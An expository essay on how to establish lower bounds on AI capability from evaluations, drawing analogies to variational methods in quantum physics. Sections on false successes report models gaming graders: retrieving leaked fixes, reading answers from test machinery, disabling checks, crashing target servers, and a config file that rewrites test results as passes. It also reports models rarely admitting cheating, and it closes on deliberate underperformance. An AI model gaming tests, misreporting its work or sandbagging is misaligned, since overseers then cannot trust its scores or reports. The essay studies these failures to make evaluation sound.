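### Sixty failed attempts

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to know whether its new model can repair a difficult fault in a large program. The testers write one prompt, build one scaffold and run 60 separate attempts from the same starting point. An attempt succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of tests that the model can't see, and all 60 attempts fail.

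Before interpreting this result, the testers define the terms of the formula. M is the set of weights the company plans to release, without its content filter. T is this one repair, so the result doesn't measure software engineering ability in general. The rule r scores a single attempt 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 otherwise. A includes any prompt or scaffold that doesn't reveal the fix, and a limited amount of fine-tuning on other repairs. B caps the tokens in each attempt and the total spending on the search for a better method.

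The 60 attempts all used the same member of A, so they put a statistical upper bound on that method's success rate but not on C, which is the best over all members of A. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a comparable result to sort tasks, placing a task in a "null set" for the current model if 128 attempts produce no success. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate then ends at about 3/128, or 2.3%. The label is reasonable for the model as sampled, but a different scaffold could move the task out of the null set without any change to the weights.

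The company's result has several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or have it but succeed only once in several hundred attempts. The scaffold may have blocked access to a file the model needed, or the token limit may have ended each attempt too early. The model may also have deliberately underperformed. Longer runs, better scaffolds and fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations, and one genuine pass under any other allowed method would prove that C is above zero despite the 60 failures.

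## Checking that a success counts

Suppose the company's testers build a second scaffold, and one of its runs passes every hidden test. In the inequality S(e) ≤ C, the lower bound on capability is the true expected score, but the testers have only what the scorer recorded. If the model found the fix online, the pass is no evidence that it can repair the program, and C may still be zero.

If a scorer accepts wrong answers, the measured score can rise above C, which would make the lower bound false. Rejecting correct answers only lowers the score, so the bound becomes looser but stays true. False successes are therefore the main risk to a claim that a model can do something.

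In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for trusting a result. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability in question, and the scorer should report success only if the agent completed the task. The converse of each should also hold, to prevent false failures. They audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found that seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

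The benchmark τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Some of its requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. An agent that returned only empty responses passed these and scored 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agent's score was therefore poor evidence that it understood ticketing rules. Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to catch this fault before testing a real model.

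### Tests that accept bad fixes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, a model changes the code and passes if the program then passes a set of hidden tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this automatic grading with human review. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) Four maintainers, who decide what goes into three of these projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

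Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

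Whether a rejected patch was a false success depends on the scoring rule. Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they were false successes under any sensible rule. Others worked but were badly written, so they count as successes at fixing the bug but not at writing a change the project would accept. METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review, because each had one attempt with no feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the problems. The acceptance rate is therefore also closer to a lower bound, but on the ability to write acceptable changes, which the automatic tests don't measure.

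Audits often mix the two directions of error. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faults were tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the bug report never mentioned. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites this audit as evidence of tests that wrong solutions could pass.

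OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Human reviewers most often blamed weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, in only 9.4% of the tasks. Only these tasks clearly threaten a lower bound. To check for this problem, people who know the code can review a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

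### Answers seen in training

A model may also pass because its training data included the solution. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

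OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix, including the line numbers, when given only a task's ID number. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

This check is a form of elicitation, so a model that doesn't recite the answer may still have seen it. Testers are better protected if they use problems whose answers were not available when the model was trained, such as privately written tasks. An unsolved problem is the extreme case. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have memorised a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, because none existed when it was trained.

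### Answers found during the test

A model may be able to look up the answer even to a new problem if the test setup gives it access to the internet or the wrong files. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's version history, which came with the task. When Cursor removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

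Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of the problems it looked up. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, those account for about 55 points of its score, yet it lost only 14 points when retrieval became much harder. A retrieved answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem itself, so a lower bound should rest on the 73.0% it scored when retrieval was harder.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found something similar in hacking exercises. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from a benchmark called Cybench, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a secret string. They audited every transcript using an AI judge, a search for suspicious commands, and human review of the disputed cases. They counted looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test machinery as cheating. When no instruction forbade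 cheating, 78 of the 210 passes involved it. Excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

They repeated the test with an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately. Results for four of the models show how differently this could turn out:

| Model | Passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, told not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
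| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Counting only clean passes gave Opus 4.8 a score of 8 out of 23. This was a valid lower bound but a very loose one, since the model solved 20 tasks when told not to cheat. The original score of 19 therefore didn't overstate what it could do, but nobody could have known that from the first run. The instruction backfired with Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 70% of tasks, up from 30%. A sterner warning reduced that to zero, and the model passed 9 tasks cleanly. With one run per task, some of these differences will be noise.

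Reading the transcript is a better check than asking the model whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. They also use an automated monitor, but it can miss cases, so its counts of cheating are lower bounds too.

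### Exploiting the grader

A model can also pass by interfering with the scoring instead of finding the answer. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call this "grader gaming". In their own evaluation logs, they found models that had disabled checks to pass coding tests. In a cybersecurity test, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and they succeeded this way in at least 4.8% of the logs.

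Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses before any model exploited them. SWE-bench runs its tests in the same container as the model's changes and accepts the results. A model can therefore add a nine-line configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that rewrites every result as a pass. Wang and colleagues built an automated auditor called BenchJack to search for tricks of this kind. On nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, it reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore not enough to show that a model solved the tasks, though the published scores may still be accurate.

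Three rounds of patching stopped BenchJack from exploiting WebArena and OSWorld. But on benchmarks where the agent and the grader shared an environment, BenchJack usually found a way around the patch, so those benchmarks need a redesign to separate the agent from the grader.

If a tester finds cheating after the fact, the score depends heavily on how the tester treats those runs. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

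Only the first of the three is suitable as a lower bound, because it gives the model no credit for a doubtful run. Discarding the doubtful runs can raise the score, because if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, this removes failures and keeps successes. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that public rankings should come with audit results, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Readers could then at least see how much of a score depends on the doubtful tasks.

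### Lucky guesses and lucky prompts

One correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of capability, because random guesses are sometimes right. The tester can repeat the task, or use questions whose answers are too complex to guess. Zhu and colleagues also warn about scorers that only check whether the right answer appears somewhere in the response, since a model could pass by listing every possible answer.

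Luck is harder to notice when testers try many prompts and keep the best. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 50 questions, and the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is 50% with every prompt. The standard deviation of each measured score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt should therefore score about

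50 + 1.87 × 7.1 ≈ 63%

although no prompt is better than any other. A tester who saw 32 correct answers out of 50 and applied the usual one-sided 95% limit would claim a true accuracy of at least about 51%, which is false for all 20 prompts.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. But some questions are easier than others whatever the prompt, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between prompts, the expected best score falls to about 59%, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

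A held-out test set removes the upward bias that comes from picking the best-scoring prompt. The testers choose the winning prompt on the first 50 questions, then score it once on new questions. Its luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 50% again. The new score still has sampling error, about 7 points for 50 questions or 2 points for 500, but it is no longer biased upwards. If testers look at the held-out score, change the prompt and try again, they are selecting on the held-out set too.

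If the testers have no new questions, they can make the confidence limit stricter to allow for the 20 tries. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 lowers the limit for 32 correct answers from 51% to about 43%, which is valid but less informative.

The same precautions apply when an AI agent does the search. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve scientific machine-learning models but had no access to the held-out test set. A separate agent computed the final scores with a standard evaluator instead of code the first agent had written.

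Evaluators can also select among repeated runs of the same method. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus on 60,000 SWE-bench Verified attempts, in which the single-attempt score varied by up to 6 points depending on the run. A company that publishes its best run could raise its score by several points without improving the model.

### When an energy estimate falls below E0

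Physicists can lose their guarantee in some of the same ways. The variational principle applies to the exact average energy of a trial wavefunction ψ, but for most systems nobody can calculate the integrals exactly. Variational Monte Carlo instead estimates the average by drawing random positions with probability proportional to |ψ|² and averaging the "local energy" Ĥψ/ψ over them.

For the parabola in the box, with L = 1 and energies in units of ħ²/m, the local energy is 1/(x(1 − x)). Its average over all positions is exactly 5, but at the centre of the box it is only 4. About 72% of random points have a local energy below E0, which is 4.935. An estimate from 100 points has a standard error of 0.22, more than three times the gap between 5 and E0, so the estimate can easily fall below E0.

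Optimising on the same points makes this worse. Take the adjustable trial x(1 − x) + b·x²(1 − x)², and suppose that the only sampled point is the centre. The local energy there is

4(1 + b/2) / (1 + b/4)

and a student who sets b to −2 gets an energy of zero. The true average energy at that b is 6.43, so the "improved" trial is worse than the parabola. One point is an absurdly small sample, but the mistake is the same as picking the best of 20 prompts on 50 questions. The remedy is the same too: fix b, then estimate the energy from new random points.

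Some approximation methods give no bound even without sampling error. Second-order perturbation theory, for example, starts from a simpler system and adds corrections. For two states with energies 0 and 1 and a coupling of strength 1 between them, it puts the lowest energy at −1, below the exact value of −0.618. The variational principle doesn't apply to this estimate because it is not the average energy of any state. Similarly, a flawed scorer measures something related to success but can err in either direction.

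The Dirac Hamiltonian, which describes electrons at speeds where relativity matters, has negative-energy states as well as positive ones, and the negative energies have no lower limit. The electron's ground state in an atom is the lowest of the positive group, so the negative-energy states lie below it. The proof of the variational principle requires that no level lie below E0, so it fails here, and simply minimising the average energy gives ever more negative numbers.

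Grader exploitation is the closest parallel in evaluations to the Dirac problem, because in both cases a harder search gets a better number by finding solutions that nobody cares about. Physicists fix the Dirac problem by building trial wavefunctions that exclude the negative-energy states, much as evaluators put the grader where the model can't access it. The failure is easier to notice in physics, because an energy that keeps plunging is obviously wrong, while a false score of 80% looks like a capable model's real score.

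Leaked answers are more like the constant trial function for the particle in a box, which gave an energy of zero because it did not satisfy the boundary conditions. In both cases the calculation may be correct, but the method was not in the allowed set.

### One success and reliable success

Suppose the company's new scaffold passes once in 60 runs, and the pass survives all these checks. This shows that the model can repair the fault at least sometimes, but it is weak evidence of how often. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is about 0.09%, or roughly one run in 1,200.

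A claim of reliability needs far more successes. To show at 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%, the testers would need 59 attempts with no failures. The paper on the 60,000 SWE-bench attempts recommends reporting pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed, as a pessimistic figure. If a model succeeds half the time on independent attempts, its pass@5, which matters to someone who can retry, is about 97%. Its pass^5, which matters to someone who needs the model to succeed every time, is about 3%.

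## Improving elicitation and judging whether scores have levelled off

With one genuine pass in 60 runs, the company has a valid lower bound on what its model can do, but a very low one. Better elicitation may raise it, but the testers will eventually have to decide that further effort isn't worthwhile. Physicists face the same decision when they improve a trial wavefunction, but they have much better ways to tell how far their calculated energy is from the true ground-state energy.

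### What to try, and in what order

It makes sense to start with the methods that take the fewest resources and end with those that might teach the model the skill. The order is then roughly prompts and examples, tools and scaffolds, longer runs, repeated attempts, and fine-tuning. The gains can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

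A tester can change a prompt in minutes, and doing so can fix failures that have little to do with ability, such as answers in the wrong format. Sometimes the gain is much larger. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to maths questions, and a version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. That version was only a few months old, but people had been prompting the GPT-3 family for almost two years, and any of them could have typed the same sentence. The low scores they had recorded were still valid lower bounds, but they were far below what a better prompt could get.

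The next step is to add tools and scaffolds, because no prompt will help a model that needs to run a program but has no way to do so. The jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflow flaws came from a scaffold. On long tasks the scaffold also has to manage memory, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. AISI uses context compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier part of the run.

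Longer runs are worth paying for once the model's tools and memory work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that extra tokens used to make little difference because many models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes. Around November 2025, new models began to make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, though the total adds up over many tasks and repeats.

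A higher limit doesn't help if the model stops early. PostTrainBench gives AI agents ten hours to train a language model. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR staff, joelbkr points out that several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Testers may therefore need to tell the model to keep going.

Starting again can work better than carrying on, because a model that has settled on a poor approach may only refine it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked agents that train other models. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, the agents spent roughly 14 million extra tokens refining their initial strategy and gained one more solved problem, which was within the noise.

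*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer runs with repeated ones. It rates solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If someone makes independent attempts and keeps the best, each tenfold increase in tokens gains exactly 400 points. For example, if one side has one attempt and the other has ten, the best of the eleven is equally likely to be any of them, so the side with ten wins at odds of 10 to 1. A single long run can gain faster than this for a while, but once its gains slow down, it is better to split the budget between several runs. Elo ratings can hide a plateau because they reflect only which solution is better, so they can keep rising while the solutions barely improve.

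Fine-tuning comes last because it is expensive and may teach the skill instead of revealing it.

### AISI's test of larger budgets

The most detailed evidence on longer runs and repeated attempts comes from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All of them used the same simple scaffold.

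These six models attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of software repairs, FrontierMath of very hard maths problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many fields. HealthBench Hard scores medical advice against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI already had on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted the Cyber CTFs, which are capture-the-flag hacking exercises like those in Cybench, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

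On the five main benchmarks, each model made five separate runs at every task under each of two conditions. With feedback, the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Without feedback, the scaffold replied only "Your answer has been saved". The cybersecurity runs all had feedback. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, so the researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to keep models from passing them by guessing. They also ended a run if another model judged that at least three answers in a row meant the same thing.

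The table shows the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow, the limit in this study, and the average gain from going beyond the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit tested | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 3 of 6 in each condition |
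| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 2 of 6 with feedback, 1 without |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | None |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 | Not compared | 50M | Not compared | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | 1 | Not compared | 100M | Not compared | 3 of 5 |

The last column depends on a definition. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level if its slope at the limit is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They measure the slope over the final doubling of the budget:

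g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, a curve counts as level if the final doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. FrontierMath has 12 tasks with five runs each, so one extra success adds 1.7 points, and the curve is level only if no run first succeeded in the second half of the budget. A model that would average one such late success still has about a 37% chance of showing none.

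### What the extra tokens bought

The usual token budgets for the two software benchmarks are already large, so the small gains there don't mean that software tasks need few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. A tester would have missed that gain by stopping at 1 million tokens, but would have missed very little by stopping at the largest usual budgets.

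In cybersecurity, models were still solving more tasks as the token budget reached its limit. They solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. With a cap of 10 million, the models would have appeared unable to do any of them.

Larger token budgets also raise scores on cyber ranges, which are whole networks built for models to attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The best run at the time completed 22 of the 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32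 in 6 of 10 attempts. No model that AISI tested finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens.

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Whether a tester should allow feedback depends on who would use the model. An attacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, but a patient asking for medical advice doesn't find out at once whether the advice is right.

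The scoring rule also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues give credit if any answer in a run was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. The published curves are therefore lower bounds for a user who can check the answers, but may be too high for one who can't.

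### Twenty times the tokens, seven times the horizon

Testers often convert scores into a time horizon. They estimate how long a skilled person would need for each task, fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time, and read off the time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. METR usually uses 50%, and AISI uses 80% for its narrow cyber tasks. The horizon describes how much human work the tasks contain, not how long a model can work unaided, as METR (2026) points out. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

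The horizon depends on the token budget because longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's.

AISI estimates that at the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The budget rose by a factor of 50/2.5 = 20, and the horizon by a factor of 14/2 = 7. If the horizon H grows as a power of the budget B, then

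H ∝ Bᵃ, where a = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

By this formula, each doubling of the budget multiplies the horizon by about 1.57. Another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens, would raise the horizon to 98 hours.

The 98-hour figure is unreliable. A power law with two free constants fits any two points exactly, so these two can't test whether the formula is right. AISI reports a rise from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model over the same two budgets. This sixfold rise is at least similar, but it comes from the same set of tasks.

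The tasks are also too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote at the time that without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later 14-hour estimate uses a penalised fit, a statistical method that avoids extreme values when there are few failures. This gives a finite estimate, but one that depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

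METR's measurements have similar problems. The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For the next model, Opus 4.6, it was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the width of that interval to a benchmark that the models had nearly exhausted. Estimates of how long tasks take humans can also be inaccurate. In one publication, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, and in another it estimated roughly 20.

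Even with perfect measurements, increasing the time horizon by the same factor needn't always be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

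A success at 50 million tokens gives a lower bound on capability with that budget or any larger one. The 98-hour figure isn't a bound, because it could be too high or too low.

### How physicists judge convergence

Physicists also improve their bounds step by step, usually by starting with a small family of trial wavefunctions and then enlarging it while keeping all the old members. The lowest energy in the larger family can't be above the lowest in the smaller one, because the larger family still includes the wavefunction that gave the earlier minimum. For the particle in a box, adding the adjustable term b·x²(1 − x)² to the parabola lowered the minimum from 5.000 to 4.93487. A third term could lower it further or leave it unchanged.

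However, the energy can stop falling well before it reaches E0. Suppose the student had instead added the term c·x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), which is antisymmetric about the middle of the box, while the ground state is symmetric. The trial's energy is then a weighted average of the parabola's 5.000 and the energy of the new term, which is at least 19.74, the lowest energy of any antisymmetric state. Any nonzero c raises the energy, so the minimum stays at 5.000. The student could add a hundred more antisymmetric terms and the curve would stay flat, 1.3% above E0. This plateau comes from the choice of family, so it doesn't show that the energy has reached the system's true minimum.

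What rescues the physicist is a second quantity, the energy variance:

Var E = ⟨Ĥ²⟩ − ⟨Ĥ⟩²

In an exact eigenstate every measurement of the energy returns the same value, so the variance is zero. In any other state it is positive. The physicist can calculate it from the trial state alone, without knowing E0. Here are the results for four trial states in the box:

| Trial state | Energy | Variance | Error in the energy |
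| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parabola | 5.000 | 5.0 | 0.065 |
| Adjustable trial, b ≈ 1.13 | 4.93487 | 0.023 | 0.00007 |
| Adjustable trial, b ≈ −4.63 | 51.07 | About 1,700 | 46 |
| sin(2πx/L) | 19.74 | 0 | 14.8 |

The student with the flat curve can tell from the variance of 5.0 that the parabola isn't an eigenstate, so a better trial must exist. The variance is also very large for the trial with b ≈ −4.63, where the energy could be mistaken for converged because it stops changing as b varies.

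The last row shows the method's weakness. The wave sin(2πx/L) is an exact eigenstate, so its variance is zero, but it is the second energy level, at four times E0. Zero variance shows that a state is an eigenstate, but not that it is the ground state. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter* (2026), a review of methods that use neural networks as trial wavefunctions, gives the same warning.

Close to the ground state, variance and energy error shrink together. The trial state's infidelity, I, is its weight outside the ground state. The energy error is exactly I times the average gap between E0 and the energies of the excited states in the trial state. For the parabola, I is 0.00145 and the average gap is 45.1, which gives the 0.065 in the table. Since I is the square of the error in the state, this is the earlier ε² rule. The variance is also proportional to I when I is small, as long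 as the mixture of excited states stays the same.

Wu, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems*, turned this into a general measure of accuracy called the V-score:

V-score = N · Var E / (E − E∞)²

N is the number of spins or particles, and E∞ is the average energy of a random state. Dividing by (E − E∞)² removes the units and makes the score independent of where one sets the zero of energy. The factor N makes scores comparable across systems of different sizes.

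Wu and colleagues calibrated the V-score on systems that other methods can solve exactly. The relative error in the energy was roughly proportional to the V-score across many kinds of system and trial state, so the score predicts the error's order of magnitude. They then applied it to systems with no exact solution. V-scores can be below 10⁻⁸ for chains of spins, but they are above 10⁻² for some magnets in which the forces between neighbouring spins conflict. Wu and colleagues expect the best available energies for those magnets to be right to only one or two digits.

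No proof supports the V-score, and Wu and colleagues think a measure that provably works in every case is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. They show that the V-score can overstate the error only by a limited amount but can understate it by any amount, since an excited state scores zero. The denominator can also cause problems. *Parametric neural-network wavefunctions across a bosonic phase transition* (2026) compares the variance with that of a simpler trial state instead, because the ground-state energy approaches zero in one limit.

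Physicists also extrapolate by plotting energy against variance for a series of improving trials, drawing a straight line and reading off the energy at zero variance. Gouraud, Srdinšek and Waintal (2026), in *A fidelity metric for quantum annealing*, estimated their errors both in this way and by comparison with a more exact method, and the results agreed. But an extrapolated energy is not guaranteed to be at or above E0. A line through the parabola and the b ≈ 1.13 trial reaches zero variance at 4.93457, which is below E0 and further from it than the better trial was. Two such different trials are a poor basis for a straight line, but a physicist with an unsolved system may not know that. Extrapolation can also lead to the wrong energy level. *Hybrid between biologically and quantum-inspired many-body states* (2025) notes that extrapolation can't tell the ground state from an excited state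 near some phase transitions, and so checks its results with an independent method.

### Why a flat score is weaker evidence

AI testers have no equivalent of the variance, which measures how nearly a trial state satisfies the eigenstate equation, Ĥψ = Eψ. A physicist can calculate it for one trial state without comparing that state with any other. Nobody knows an equation that the best prompt or scaffold must satisfy, so a tester can see only that the score has stopped rising, just as the student who keeps adding antisymmetric terms sees only that the energy has stopped falling.

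HealthBench had the clearest plateau in AISI's study. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But the models hardly ever used the full 10 million. Every run without feedback, and 99.5% of runs with it, ended because the model was repeating its answer. Most of the flat part of the curve therefore comes from runs that had already stopped. A model that repeats itself has probably run out of ideas, at least for that run.

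Longer runs brought only weak gains on HealthBench, but the model had not reached its limit. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget between ten shorter runs, the success rate rose from 50% with one long run to 78% with at least one success in ten. They counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same change raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. They describe the weak HealthBench gains from longer runs as a property of their protocol and warn that other scaffolds might do better.

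Splitting the budget can also lower the score. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. These two ways of spending a budget aren't nested as the physicist's families are, because ten short runs don't contain the long one. To guarantee that adding a method never lowers the best result, a tester has to try both and keep the better result.

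METR staff had a similar experience with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems. According to joelbkr, the scores of models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept rising with the number of attempts, although staff had expected them to level off quickly because the problems seemed far too hard for the models. A hint of flattening between 12 and 20 attempts disappeared when METR collected more data. Within a single attempt, scores typically did level off as the attempt got longer. Because a model can see its score as it works on RE-Bench, a simple scaffold that starts again several times and keeps the best solution would let the score keep rising.

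The choice of tasks can also produce a plateau. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, shows that success on a single task goes from unlikely to likely over a fairly narrow range of budgets, even when the curve for the whole benchmark is smooth. If 50 tasks in a benchmark needed about 100,000 tokens each and the other 50 needed 20 million, the score would rise to 50% and stay there while the budget grew a hundredfold. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would report a convincing plateau.

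Faulty scoring could also make scores level off, since a larger budget doesn't help with a task whose tests reject correct answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models reached about 70% with ten runs, leaving about 30% unsolved, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. The match is partly a coincidence because some broken tasks are too easy to pass, but faulty tests may explain some of the levelling off.

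Some plateaus may be real. METR (2026) draws agents' scores as levelling off at lower spending than people's, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from Barnett and Thiergart's institute, MIRI, finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examines, but that the largest useful budget grows over time. Testers who base this year's budget on last year's plateau will therefore tend to stop too soon.

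The nearest thing to a V-score for evaluations would be a record of how often a better method later raised a curve that had levelled off under one protocol. Testers could compile this from past cases, but they could compare the plateaus only with later successes, whereas Wu and colleagues had exact answers. AISI is working on something more modest, a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation, which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows.

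For now, the best check on a plateau is to change whatever might be causing it. If the company's model still passes only about one run in 60 with ten times the tokens, the testers should look at how the failed runs ended. They should raise any limit that runs hit, and try fresh starts or a scaffold that makes the model change its approach where runs ended in repetition. If new prompts, other scaffolds, longer runs and fine-tuning all fail to change the success rate, the plateau becomes much more convincing. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to fail for the same reason unless the model is deliberately underperforming.

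## Allowing for a model that holds back

Deliberate underperformance has no counterpart in physics. Neither a trial wavefunction's average energy nor the system's Hamiltonian changes because someone is trying to estimate E0. But a language model processes the test itself, and its answers can depend on what the test seems to be for. Its failures may then share a cause unrelated to ability.

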